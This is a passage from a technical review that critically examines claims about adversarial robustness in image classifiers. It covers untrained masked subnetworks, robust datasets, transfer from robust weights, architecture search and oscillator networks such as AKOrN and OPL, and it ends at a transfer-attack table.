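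They also ran the same search inside networks that were already trained. Subnetworks of adversarially trained networks were consistently the most robust, followed by those of untrained networks and then those of ordinarily trained networks. It is surprising that ordinary training gave worse results than no training, since it teaches a network to recognise the images. Fu and colleagues suggest that it also makes the features too sensitive. When they added random noise to images, the features in the last convolutional layer of an ordinarily trained ResNet18 changed a lot, while those of an adversarially trained one changed little. Even so, the search found decently robust subnetworks inside ordinarily trained networks whose own robust accuracy was almost zero.

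The ranking supports claim C within Fu and colleagues' experiments, since searching adversarially trained weights produced the best subnetworks. But this advantage depends on the weights being trained for the same task. When they searched a ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 subnetwork, the result was 1.68 points less robust than a subnetwork of a random ResNet18, at a remaining ratio of 5%. A single random network could serve several tasks, with a separate mask for each. A mask needs only one bit per weight, about 3% of the storage of the usual 32-bit weights.

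### Switching between subnetworks at random

Fu and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples made on one subnetwork often failed on another from the same random network. They used this to build a defence, Random RST Switch (R2S), which picks one of six subnetworks at random each time it classifies an image. The six subnetworks keep 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the network's weights.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Dense ResNet18 | R2S, ResNet18 | Dense WideResNet32 | R2S, WideResNet32 |
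|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.73% | 77.49% | 85.93% | 81.87% |
| PGD-20 | 50.19% | 63.93% | 52.27% | 67.55% |
| PGD-20 with EoT over the six subnetworks | – | 57.59% | – | 64.98% |
| PGD-20 on the six averaged outputs | – | 59.05% | – | 62.10% |
| AutoAttack | 46.39% | 51.92% | 49.66% | 56.06% |

The apparent gain of almost 14 points for ResNet18 under PGD-20 comes from a test that is mostly a transfer attack, not a white-box one. The attacker makes the adversarial examples on one randomly chosen subnetwork, and R2S then draws again, getting a different subnetwork five times out of six.

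With EoT, which here averages the gradients of all six subnetworks, the attack reduced the robust accuracy of the ResNet18 version to 57.59%. AutoAttack, a standard attack, reduced it further, to 51.92%. The EoT attack was designed for this defence, so it should have done at least as well.

Even 51.92% may be too high, because Fu and colleagues ran AutoAttack with its default settings rather than as AutoAttack-rand, the version for random defences. If they followed their general rule for testing R2S here too, AutoAttack made its adversarial examples on a single subnetwork. A better test would combine AutoAttack's methods with averaging over all six subnetworks.

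A better attack could lower the figure only so far, because the attacker has to choose one altered image before the subnetwork is drawn. On average, that can't do more damage than attacking each subnetwork with an image made for it, so the robust accuracy of R2S is at least the average robust accuracy of its six subnetworks. For ResNet18, AutoAttack results exist for four of the six, and they average 44.7%. Those results are themselves upper bounds, so the true figure for R2S is probably between about 45% and 52%. The dense network has 46.39%, so switching might add five points or nothing.

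Switching also works with trained weights. When Fu and colleagues switched between subnetworks of an adversarially trained ResNet18, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.84 points higher than with untrained subnetworks, and clean accuracy was 1.58 points higher. Any gain from R2S comes from randomness and from differences between the subnetworks, not from leaving the weights untrained.

### A retest with 99% of the weights removed

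Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed independent test in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*. They ran the public code of Fu and colleagues on a ResNet34 at a pruning rate of 99% and compared it with their own search and several forms of adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on CIFAR-100 and 2/255 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

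| Method | Weights | Share kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense adversarial training | trained | 100% | 43.26% | 36.63% | 53.92% |
| FlyingBird | trained | 1% | 45.86% | 35.91% | 37.70% |
| HYDRA | trained | 1% | 42.73% | 33.00% | 43.18% |
| Search of Fu and colleagues | random | 1% | 34.95% | 21.96% | 17.54% |
| Search of Liu and colleagues | random, −1 or +1 | 1% | 45.06% | 34.83% | 33.04% |

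FlyingBird removes and restores weights during adversarial training. HYDRA adversarially trains a full network, selects weights by score and then trains those again.

At 99% pruning, the method of Fu and colleagues falls eight points below dense adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 36 points below it on ImageNet100. But Fu and colleagues had reported good results only for pruning rates between 60% and 95%. Liu and colleagues tested the same rule, a uniform pruning rate across layers, in their own search. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.85% at 50% pruning, peaked at 43.23% at 80%, and was still 41.12% at 95%, but fell to 34.57% at 99%. The peak nearly equals the 43.26% of dense adversarial training and is the closest thing to an independent confirmation of the original claim under AutoAttack.

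The drop at 99% occurs because layers differ greatly in size, and pruning them all at the same rate leaves very few weights in the small ones. The first layer of a network like this may have 1,728 weights, of which 17 would remain. Every image has to pass through those 17 weights, and adding or removing one changes the output a lot, which also makes the search unstable.

Liu and colleagues therefore let the pruning rate depend on the size of the layer. If layer i has nᵢ weights and keeps kᵢ of them, their rule is

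k₁/n₁ᵖ = k₂/n₂ᵖ = … for all layers

With p = 1 every layer keeps the same share of its weights, and with p = 0 every layer keeps the same number. In a two-layer network with 1,728 weights in one layer and 589,824 in the other, pruning 99% of the weights with p = 1 leaves 17 and 5,898. With p = 0.5 it leaves about 304 and 5,612, so the small layer keeps 18 times as many weights while the large one keeps only about 5% fewer. At 99% pruning the best setting was p = 0.1, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.57% to 44.88%.

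They made two other changes. The first was to draw every weight as −1 or +1, which saves memory and removes the multiplications. This did not reduce robustness. With the right settings, signed Kaiming constant reached 45.04% and the binary weights 45.06%. But larger weights in the last layer produce larger output scores, and the gradients then vanish on images the network gets right and grow too large on images it gets wrong. The second change was therefore to add a normalisation layer at the end to rescale the scores, which added about four points at p = 0.1. Adding this layer to the method of Fu and colleagues helped less, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 34.95% to 37.23%.

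### How much the binary subnetworks show

In the same study, adversarial training of the weights usually gave higher robust accuracy than the subnetwork search. On the ResNet34, the binary subnetwork reached 45.06%, compared with 49.07% for dense adversarial training with the TRADES loss and 45.86% for FlyingBird with the same number of weights. Dense adversarial training was also ahead on the ResNet18, 41.50% to 39.65%, and on the ResNet50, 43.24% to 42.72%. The subnetwork was ahead only on the ResNet34, against dense adversarial training without TRADES, and its clean accuracy there was lower, 76.59% compared with 80.99%.

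The subnetwork's advantage over small dense networks is also smaller than it first appears. In the main results of Liu and colleagues, an adversarially trained network with about as many parameters as the subnetwork has 38.81% robust accuracy. Their full results include two such networks, and the better one has 42.01%, which reduces the subnetwork's advantage from six points to three.

The comparison with Fu and colleagues may also be somewhat unfair. Liu and colleagues say they shortened Fu and colleagues' search to 100 passes through the data, but don't make clear whether they did this for every dataset. Their own search ran for 400 passes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

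On CIFAR-100 the binary subnetworks scored 1.80 points below dense adversarial training, and on ImageNet100 they scored almost 21 points below it. Part of the ImageNet100 gap comes from restricting the weights to −1 and +1. When Liu and colleagues restricted the dense network in the same way and trained it adversarially, it scored 34.20%, only slightly more than the subnetwork. Random weights may be a handicap on harder images, or a network with 1% of its weights and only two possible values for them may be too small for the task. The trained networks with 1% of their weights outperformed the binary subnetwork by less than 21 points, which favours the second explanation for much of the gap.

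Both studies fitted their masks to adversarial examples, so neither is evidence against claim B, that some part of the system must be fitted to such examples. Liu and colleagues also ran their search on clean images, and at 99% pruning it found a CIFAR-10 subnetwork with 93.99% clean accuracy. They did not report the subnetwork's robust accuracy, which would have tested B directly.

The masks they found in effect removed whole channels and kept only some of the weights in the rest. In one layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, 40% of the channels had no weights left, and the channels missing from the output of one layer lined up with those missing from the input of the next. Random pruning at this rate would almost never empty even one channel. Fu and colleagues had failed when they forced the mask to keep or remove whole channels, so the choice of individual weights within a channel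 still seems to matter.

### Later work

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for making networks both small and robust. Of these, only the method of Fu and colleagues did not train the weights after the mask search. Piras and colleagues also criticise how researchers test these methods. They list AutoAttack results for only nine of the 26 and none for Fu and colleagues' method, although the supplement to Fu and colleagues' paper contains some.

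Recent research has focused on making the search more reliable. The mask depends on a ranking of scores, so when many scores are close together, small changes can replace a large part of the subnetwork. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) look for scores that still give a robust mask after a small disturbance. At each step they change the scores slightly in the direction that makes the loss worse, compute the update at the changed scores, and then undo the change. This applies the min-max idea to the scores as well as to the image.

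Piras and colleagues tested their search mainly on adversarially trained networks. It helped most where a good mask was hardest to choose. With 99% of a VGG16's weights removed, and before any further training, the search raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 24.22% to 36.41% for one pruning method. With 80% removed, the gain was less than one percentage point. They also applied the search to random networks, following Fu and colleagues, with only 20 passes through the data.

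*Double-Scoring* (2026), which is about finding strong lottery tickets in general, argues that the main difficulty with edge-popup is having to set each layer's sparsity by hand, and that its optimisation works well enough. The paper's modified search removes that choice. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result at 99% pruning, where changing only the allocation between layers gained ten points.

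The evidence is weakest on full ImageNet. Piras and colleagues left random networks out of their ImageNet experiments because, after a search of 20 passes, accuracy without further training was too low. This is not a failed replication of the result from Fu and colleagues, who had used 100 passes. But the main evidence that the result holds at that scale is still Fu and colleagues' comparison of a ResNet101 subnetwork with a much shallower ResNet18.

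## Transfer experiments: masks, data and starting weights that carry robustness

The subnetworks of Fu and colleagues are robust even though their weights are untrained. The information about adversarial examples came through the mask, which the search fitted to images attacked with PGD. The subnetworks are therefore evidence against claim A, that someone must fit the weights to adversarial examples, but not against claim B, that someone must fit at least one part of the system to them.

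Other researchers have transferred robustness through the training images, starting weights copied from a robust network, or only the first layers of a network. One group varied the random starting weights and trained without adversarial examples.

### How much information a mask can hold

A mask that keeps a share p of N weights is one of a very large number of possible masks. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the most information, in bits, that the choice of mask can carry. For large N it is close to

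N × [ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ]

A ResNet18 has 11.17 million weights. A mask that keeps 20% of them can carry up to 0.72 bits per weight, or about 8 million bits (1 MB) in total. A mask that keeps 5% can carry up to 3.2 million bits, and one that keeps 1% up to 0.9 million. Trained weights in the usual 32-bit format take up 357 million bits.

Although the mask's 8 million bits are only about 2% of that, they could store the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 166,000 bits, almost 50 times over. The search can therefore learn a great deal from the data even when the weights stay at their random values.

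The 8 million bits are an upper bound on the information the subnetwork gained from the training images, clean or attacked, because Fu and colleagues drew the weights before the search used any data. The actual amount is probably lower, because many masks are likely to work about equally well, and picking any one of them takes less information than picking a particular one.

### Is mask search a form of training?

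A robust scratch ticket can be seen as an adversarially trained network in which each weight is limited to two values, its random value θᵢ or 0. Mask search chooses between those two values, while ordinary adversarial training can choose any real number. Both use the same data, attack and loss, and both use gradients. Researchers already call it training when weights can take only a few values. For example, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a dense network whose weights could only be −1 or +1.

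Selecting connections is arguably a choice of structure, because the surviving weights keep their values and deciding which connections exist is part of designing an architecture. Fu and colleagues take this view. They cite earlier research in which the locations of the weights held most of the information that training encodes, and they suggest that training the architecture may complement training the weights. Their search also worked inside ordinarily trained networks that had almost no robustness of their own, so selection alone can produce robustness.

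If the mask were simply a good structure, however, it should also work well with other weights. In Fu and colleagues' retraining tests, a finished mask usually did no better with new, adversarially trained weights than with its original random weights. Much of what the search finds therefore seems specific to the weights it was given, which fits the first view better.

The subnetworks refute claim A if mask search is a choice of structure, but not if it is training. They don't refute claim B in either case. A cleaner test of claim A would train all the weights in the ordinary way and use adversarial examples to change something else.

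### Training images made with a robust network

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They started from the idea that some useful features of images are robust and others are not. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f assigns a number f(x) to each image x. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so it should produce a robust network if the only useful features in the training images are robust.

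Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps under the l2 norm, at a limit of 0.5. Let g(x) be the output of its second-to-last layer for image x.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Change this second image in 1,000 gradient steps so that its g comes as close as possible to g(x).
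4. Give the result the label of x and add it to the new dataset.

The robust network responds to the new image much as it does to x. The patterns it does not use should still come from the randomly chosen image, so they should not help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust, l2 limit 0.25 | Robust, l2 limit 0.5 |
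|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from other images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, dataset made with an ordinarily trained network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last row is a control that used the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. The robustness disappeared, so the robustness in the two rows above must come from the adversarially trained network. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which suggests that the images were not just a way of copying the filter's weights. Gradient masking also looks unlikely, since accuracy at the 0.25 limit levelled off at about 48% even with 2,500 PGD steps.

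These networks are only a partial counterexample to claim A. At the 0.5 limit, they reach less than half the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network, and their clean accuracy is lower. They are not a counterexample to claim B, because adversarial examples influenced the filter used to make every training image.

Limited capacity can't explain the robust dataset's shortfall. Its 50,000 images hold about 1.2 billion bits, roughly 150 times the capacity of the mask, yet the masks came much closer to matching adversarial training, though the comparison is rough because the threat models differ. One likely reason is that mask search attacks the network it is building and can correct each new weakness, while the robust dataset is finished before the new network exists.

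Ilyas and colleagues measured where robust accuracy was lost at the 0.25 limit. The network had 77.33% robust accuracy on the constructed images it was trained on, 62.49% on test images constructed in the same way, and 48.27% on the original test images. Accuracy therefore fell about 15 points between the training images and new constructed images, and another 14 between those and the original test images.

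*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tests a different explanation, that robust datasets give no protection against "bugs". These are adversarial examples, if they exist, that fool a network without exploiting any useful feature. If the explanation were right, bugs should make up most of the successful attacks on a network trained on a robust dataset. But most successful attacks on a ResNet50 trained on a robust version of CIFAR-10 appeared to exploit non-robust features, even at the perturbation sizes where the gap to adversarial training exists. The network's features were also more like those of ordinarily trained networks than those of adversarially trained ones. The filter therefore seems to have left non-robust features in the images, and the network learned them through ordinary training. This casts doubt on an assumption behind step 3, that matching g leaves all other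 features of the starting image unchanged.

### Starting from a robust network

Weights can also carry robustness from one task to another. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) took transformers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255 and adapted them to new datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 (photographs of everyday objects). They trained on either clean images alone or adversarial examples, and updated either every weight or only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. The table gives results for one of the transformers, Swin-B, with robust accuracy measured under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

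| Adaptation of the robust Swin-B | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Caltech256 clean | Caltech256 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, all weights | 98.66% | 0.92% | 87.89% | 0.16% |
| Clean images, last layer | 90.33% | 21.91% | 85.01% | 47.10% |
| Adversarial examples, all weights | 93.02% | 59.12% | 77.35% | 49.13% |
| Adversarial examples, last layer | 84.16% | 37.30% | 81.79% | 54.47% |

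On Caltech256, training only the last layer on clean images, with robust starting weights, gave 47.10% robust accuracy, two points less than adversarially training all the weights. Training all the weights on clean images from the same starting point gave almost no robust accuracy. Robust starting weights therefore help only if ordinary training doesn't change them much.

Less robustness carried over to CIFAR-10, probably because the ImageNet features suit its small images less well. Hua and colleagues tested this explanation on five datasets. Adversarial last-layer training tended to do well in robust accuracy on the datasets where last-layer training on clean images came close to full training in clean accuracy (correlation 0.896).

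The 47.10% may be too high, because Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on networks they had adapted with adversarial examples. Even among those, the ones with only a new last layer did much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, one had 45.45% robust accuracy under PGD and 30.9% under AutoAttack at the same limit. The networks in which more weights could change lost about 5 to 9 points.

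Hua and colleagues also tried the reverse, using adversarial examples to adapt an ordinarily trained Swin-B. Updating only the last layer gave 1.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.60% on Caltech256. The last layer can only recombine features that an attacker can already change. A mask can act on every layer, which may be why Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks inside ordinarily trained networks without updating any weights.

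Updating all the weights worked much better, reaching 51.79% on CIFAR-10 and 34.77% on Caltech256, but a robust start gave higher results on both. For the other transformer, ViT-B, the robust start added only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues call robust pretraining necessary, but their results support this only for methods that update few weights. In the *Guide to Robust Generalization*, ordinary pretraining on large datasets gave the best results when the adversarial fine-tuning was long and updated all the weights.

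The starting weights of the last layer alone also affect robustness. A new task needs a new last layer, which usually starts with random weights. Hua and colleagues first fitted this layer to adversarial examples and then trained the whole network adversarially. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack across five datasets from 48.3% to 57.0%. On Caltech256, first fitting the layer to clean images instead gave more than half of the gain under PGD, so that part of the gain doesn't come from extra information about adversarial examples. A likely explanation is that a random last layer causes large early updates that damage the robust features in the earlier layers.

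None of these networks is a counterexample to claim A or B, since their starting weights came from adversarial training. But the last-layer results suggest that the adversarial examples need not come from the new dataset, because adversarial training on ImageNet made the Caltech256 classifier fairly robust, at least to PGD.

### Adversarial training of some of the layers

If a new last layer can inherit robustness from the layers before it, perhaps only the early layers need adversarial training. Craig, Andle and colleagues studied this with a theorem and an experiment in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

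They call the first part of a network semirobust if some function of its output still agrees with the correct label, on average, under the worst allowed change to the input. Their main theorem is that the remaining layers are then semirobust too, under two assumptions. The first is that each later layer shares at least a certain amount of information with the one before it. The second is that a measure of the dependence between the two layers is at most U, and that the later layer's agreement with the label under attack exceeds the earlier layer's by at least 1 + U.

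That last requirement comes close to assuming what the theorem is meant to prove. Any later layer that agrees with the label better than a semirobust layer does is itself semirobust by definition. The requirement may also be impossible to meet. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, average agreement can't exceed 1. A semirobust layer already has some positive agreement, so the next layer can't add 1 or more to it. The theorem therefore gives little information about how small the adversarially trained part of a real network can be.

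Craig and colleagues trained each network in the ordinary way and then adversarially. They kept the adversarially trained early layers but restored the last 4 or 12 layers to their weights from before adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | All layers adversarially trained | Last 4 layers ordinary | Last 12 layers ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
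| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.45% | 32.12% | 16.60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.38% | 14.65% | 1.16% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 41.66% | 33.85% | 28.32% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 20.32% | 4.68% | 0.07% |

On CIFAR-10 the mixed networks kept about 40% to 80% of the original robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 three of the four results were below 5%, one of them almost zero. Part of the loss may come from a poor fit between the two halves, because the restored layers had never received input from the adversarially trained ones. A fairer test would freeze the early layers and train the later ones on clean images, which Hua and colleagues did for the last layer only.

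Craig and colleagues instead froze the early layers and trained the later ones on adversarial examples. The ResNet-18 with 12 restored layers got back to 40.13% on CIFAR-10 after an average of 8.3 passes through the data, compared with 120 for the original training. By then every layer had been adversarially trained, so this doesn't show that adversarially training only part of a network is enough. It doesn't show a saving in computation either, because the frozen layers came from a full run of adversarial training.

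The amount of information shared between layers didn't explain the results well, because later layers with ordinary training often shared about as much with neighbouring layers as robust ones did. Craig and colleagues concede that their measure may not capture everything that matters.

### Changing only the random starting weights

The masks, the robust datasets and the copied weights all depended on adversarial examples at some stage. An experiment that changes only how the random weights are drawn and then trains on clean data can test claim B, because it does not depend on adversarial examples.

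Drawing different starting weights with the same initialization rule seems to matter little. *TREND* (2020) reports an experiment with ten networks per architecture that differed only in their random seed. The experiment counted how many adversarial images made on one network also fooled another. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 8,166, with a deviation of only 104. The choice of training algorithm had a significant effect. But the experiment measured how well attacks transfer, and networks with equal transfer rates can still differ in white-box robustness.

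Changing the initialization rule itself can have a large effect on robustness. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) mainly studied graph networks, which classify the items in a network of links. The items were scientific papers linked by citations, from the Cora and CiteSeer datasets. The attacker could add or remove links, up to a limit that ranged from 10% to 40% of the total. They trained two-layer networks on clean data with different spreads of initial weights, and repeated each run ten times.

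Larger initial weights made the networks easier to attack. When the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the links, networks with large initial weights lost 5 to 15 points more accuracy than those with small ones. During training, accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising until it levelled off, so stopping early gave a more robust network with slightly lower clean accuracy. Ennadir and colleagues also proved an upper bound on an attack's effect, and this bound grows with the initial weights. But it roughly doubles per layer with every pass through the data, so after the 300 passes they used, it is far too loose to explain the measured differences.

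The largest effect came from an image classifier trained on MNIST with four standard initialisations. All four versions had similar clean accuracy, but under PGD at a limit of 0.1, the best and worst differed by about 60 points in accuracy. The attack was fairly crude because its step size was also 0.1, so a single step covered the whole allowed distance. A finer search might have found more adversarial examples for the best network and narrowed the gap.

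Adversarial examples could have influenced these networks only if someone had used attack results to choose between them. Even then, choosing one of four initialisations would provide only 2 bits of information, and choosing one of 300 stopping points about 8, compared with up to 8 million for a mask. If the MNIST gap persists under stronger attacks, robustness can vary greatly with almost no information from adversarial examples. But Ennadir and colleagues compared the initialisations only with each other, not with adversarial training, so their results don't show that a good initialisation can replace it.

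## Architecture experiments: unusual networks trained on clean images

A designer can also change a network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them, without using adversarial examples. If a network with an unusual architecture became robust through ordinary training on clean images, it would refute claim B, that robustness requires fitting some part of the system to adversarial examples, and also claim A. If it were also more robust than the best adversarially trained network, it would refute claim C.

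### Networks built from ordinary parts

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, compared all 6,466 networks in a standard collection. The networks share an overall layout and differ in a small repeated unit with six connections. Each connection is a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution, an average over neighbouring values, an unchanged copy or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct networks. All the networks had the same ordinary training, and Jung and colleagues attacked them with a one-step attack, two versions of PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack.

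Among networks with the same number of parameters, mean robust accuracy ranged from 20% to 41%, which suggests that architecture makes a real difference. But the mean includes results at perturbation limits as small as 0.1/255, one-eightieth of the usual 8/255, so it isn't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

Jung and colleagues also tested a shortcut for finding robust architectures. The Jacobian of a network lists how fast each output changes with each input value, so a network with a small Jacobian should be harder to attack. The Jacobian's size predicted the ranking of the networks well at small limits but not at larger ones. A likely reason is that the Jacobian describes the network at a single image, and a larger limit lets the attacker move too far from that image for the description to stay accurate.

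Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, searched for a robust architecture by evolution. In each generation they made four altered copies of the current network, trained them on clean images and kept the fittest candidate. Once the networks were accurate enough on clean images, the fitness score was

F = 17 · C · A / (C + 16 · A)

Here C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly after a one-step attack at 8/255. The best network had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, which gives F = 0.798. F mainly rewards clean accuracy, because it stays close to C unless A is very low.

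With longer ordinary training, the network's clean accuracy rose to 93.47% and A under the one-step attack rose to 47.88%. Under PGD-20, the 20-step attack, A was 0.13%, so resistance to one gradient step gave almost no protection against twenty. Valentim and colleagues concluded that calling the network robust would be misleading. They had used the one-step attack in the search because they expected a stronger one to bring every candidate's accuracy close to zero, which would leave the search no way to tell them apart.

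NERO-Net would not have refuted claim B even if it had withstood PGD, because adversarial examples guided the choice of architecture. But they supplied very little information. Choosing one of five candidates in each generation gives at most 2.3 bits, or about 230 bits over 100 generations, compared with up to 8 million bits for the masks of Fu and colleagues.

After adversarial training against l∞ attacks, the evolved architecture was less robust than the one the search started from. It kept 40.40% of its correct answers under AutoAttack, while the original kept 47.13% with an eighth of the parameters. Under l2 attacks, the evolved architecture did better, keeping 70.98% compared with the original's 60.79%.

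Kolmogorov-Arnold networks change the units as well as the connections. A normal unit applies a fixed function to the sum of its weighted inputs, whereas a Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns a separate curve for each connection and adds up the results. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested three such image classifiers. The table compares them with NERO-Net on CIFAR-10. The one-step attacks used a limit of 8/255 for NERO-Net and a slightly smaller limit of 0.03 for the other networks. PGD used 8/255 throughout, with 20 steps for NERO-Net and 100 steps from three starting points for the others. The NERO-Net figures are shares of the images it classified correctly before the attack.

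| Network | One-step attack, ordinary training | PGD, ordinary training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERO-Net | 47.88% | 0.13% | 44.69% |
| KAN-Mixers | 25.64% | 7.59% | 41.37% |
| KANICE | 36.42% | 6.08% | 37.32% |
| PoolKANNeXt | 18.96% | 2.29% | 54.59% |

Under PGD, none of the ordinarily trained networks reached the 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer.

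KANICE did better on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it had 37.59% robust accuracy under PGD after ordinary training. Other results make that figure doubtful. Under a one-step attack, accuracy fell only from 65.34% at ε = 0.01 to 55.94% at ε = 0.09, a limit nine times larger. Meymani and Razavi-Far also used C&W, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and they list no limit for it. An attacker without a limit can replace the image completely, yet accuracy under C&W was still 66.15%. An attack that fails this often is not a good test, and the study includes no gradient-free attack that could show whether the network is robust.

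### How an oscillator network works

Oscillator networks depart further from the usual design and have much higher reported robustness. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) introduces AKOrN, a network whose units each hold a direction instead of a single number. In two dimensions, such a unit is like the hand of a clock. The units influence one another as in the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how connected oscillators synchronize.

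At each step, an oscillator turns at its own learned pace and is also subject to pulls from the image and from other oscillators. In symbols, the update for oscillator i is

Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ )

xᵢ ← (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / ‖xᵢ + γΔxᵢ‖

The vector xᵢ is the oscillator's current direction and has length 1. The matrix Ωᵢ produces its own rotation. The vector cᵢ is the pull from the image or the previous layer, and the matrices Jᵢⱼ determine the pulls from the other oscillators. The step size is γ, and dividing by the length ‖·‖ makes the result a direction again. The projection Proj removes the part of the pull that lies along xᵢ, because that part would only lengthen or shorten the vector:

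Proj(y) = y − ⟨y, xᵢ⟩xᵢ

where ⟨y, xᵢ⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

For example, suppose an oscillator points along (1, 0), at 0°, and the total pull on it is (0.6, 0.8), at 53°. The projection leaves (0, 0.8). With γ = 1, and ignoring the oscillator's own rotation, the sum is (1, 0.8), at 39°, so the oscillator has turned most of the way towards the pull.

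After a few such steps, the network forms weighted sums of the oscillators and passes on the lengths of these sums. The lengths depend on the oscillators' relative directions, so turning all the oscillators by the same angle doesn't change them. Training adjusts Ω, J and the other weights by ordinary gradient descent on clean images. The oscillators usually start in random directions, so the same image can produce slightly different outputs each time.

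*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) gives an intuitive reason why this might help. If a perturbation disturbs only some of the oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back. The argument is weaker for an l∞ attack, which can change every pixel at once and so disturb the neighbours too.

### The reported results

Miyato and colleagues trained two versions of AKOrN on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack at 8/255, using EoT to average the gradients over the random starts. The convolutional version had 88.91% clean accuracy and 58.91% robust accuracy. The version that also used attention had 91.23% and 51.56%. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 94.41% and 0.00%.

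AKOrN was also compared with ResNets trained on images with random noise, which needs no adversarial examples either. The best of these ResNets had 83.9% clean accuracy and 25.5% robust accuracy, while an AKOrN with two-dimensional oscillators had 84.6% and 64.9%. The 25.5% is well below what adversarial training achieves, but it is a useful reference point because gradient attacks usually work on ResNets.

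Habibi and colleagues added a training stage before the network sees any labels, and called the combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). In this stage they make two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping, and train the network to predict its internal description of one version from the other. A second copy of the network changes more slowly, because its weights are a running average of the first copy's. They then keep the slow copy, add a classification layer and train it on labelled clean images, without generating adversarial examples in either stage.

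Their ablation measures each part's contribution. All figures are for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack-rand, the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at 8/255 with 20 draws per gradient.

| Network | Predictive pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN, two-dimensional oscillators | no | 84.99% | 64.98% |
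| OPL, two-dimensional oscillators | yes | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| OPL, four-dimensional oscillators | yes | 92.06% | 0.03% |

Pre-training does not improve the robustness of a ResNet-50, but it raises AKOrN's by 11.65 points. The exact form of pre-training seems less important. In an early comparison with 400 passes of pre-training, the chosen method gave 76.56% and a simpler one, SimSiam, gave 74.80%, though a third, BYOL, gave only 46.15%.

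Taken at face value, OPL's results refute all three claims. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.63%, almost three points above the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network, and Habibi and colleagues estimate that OPL took 358 times less computation to train. On CIFAR-100, they report 50.44%, nearly eight points above the adversarially trained record of 42.66%. The comparison isn't exact, because the records come from RobustBench, which excludes random networks and uses the four attacks in standard AutoAttack. OPL's figures come from AutoAttack-rand, which has only two attacks, both forms of PGD.

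### The transfer attack

OPL's own test results contradict the 76.63%. Habibi and colleagues tested OPL on adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. The last column of the table gives results for l2 attacks with a limit of 0.5.

| Attack on OPL, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, l∞ at 8/255 | Accuracy, l2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.81% | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% | 82.32% |
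| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% | 82.11% |
| AutoAttack-rand | 76.63% | – |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 70.59% | 78.52% |

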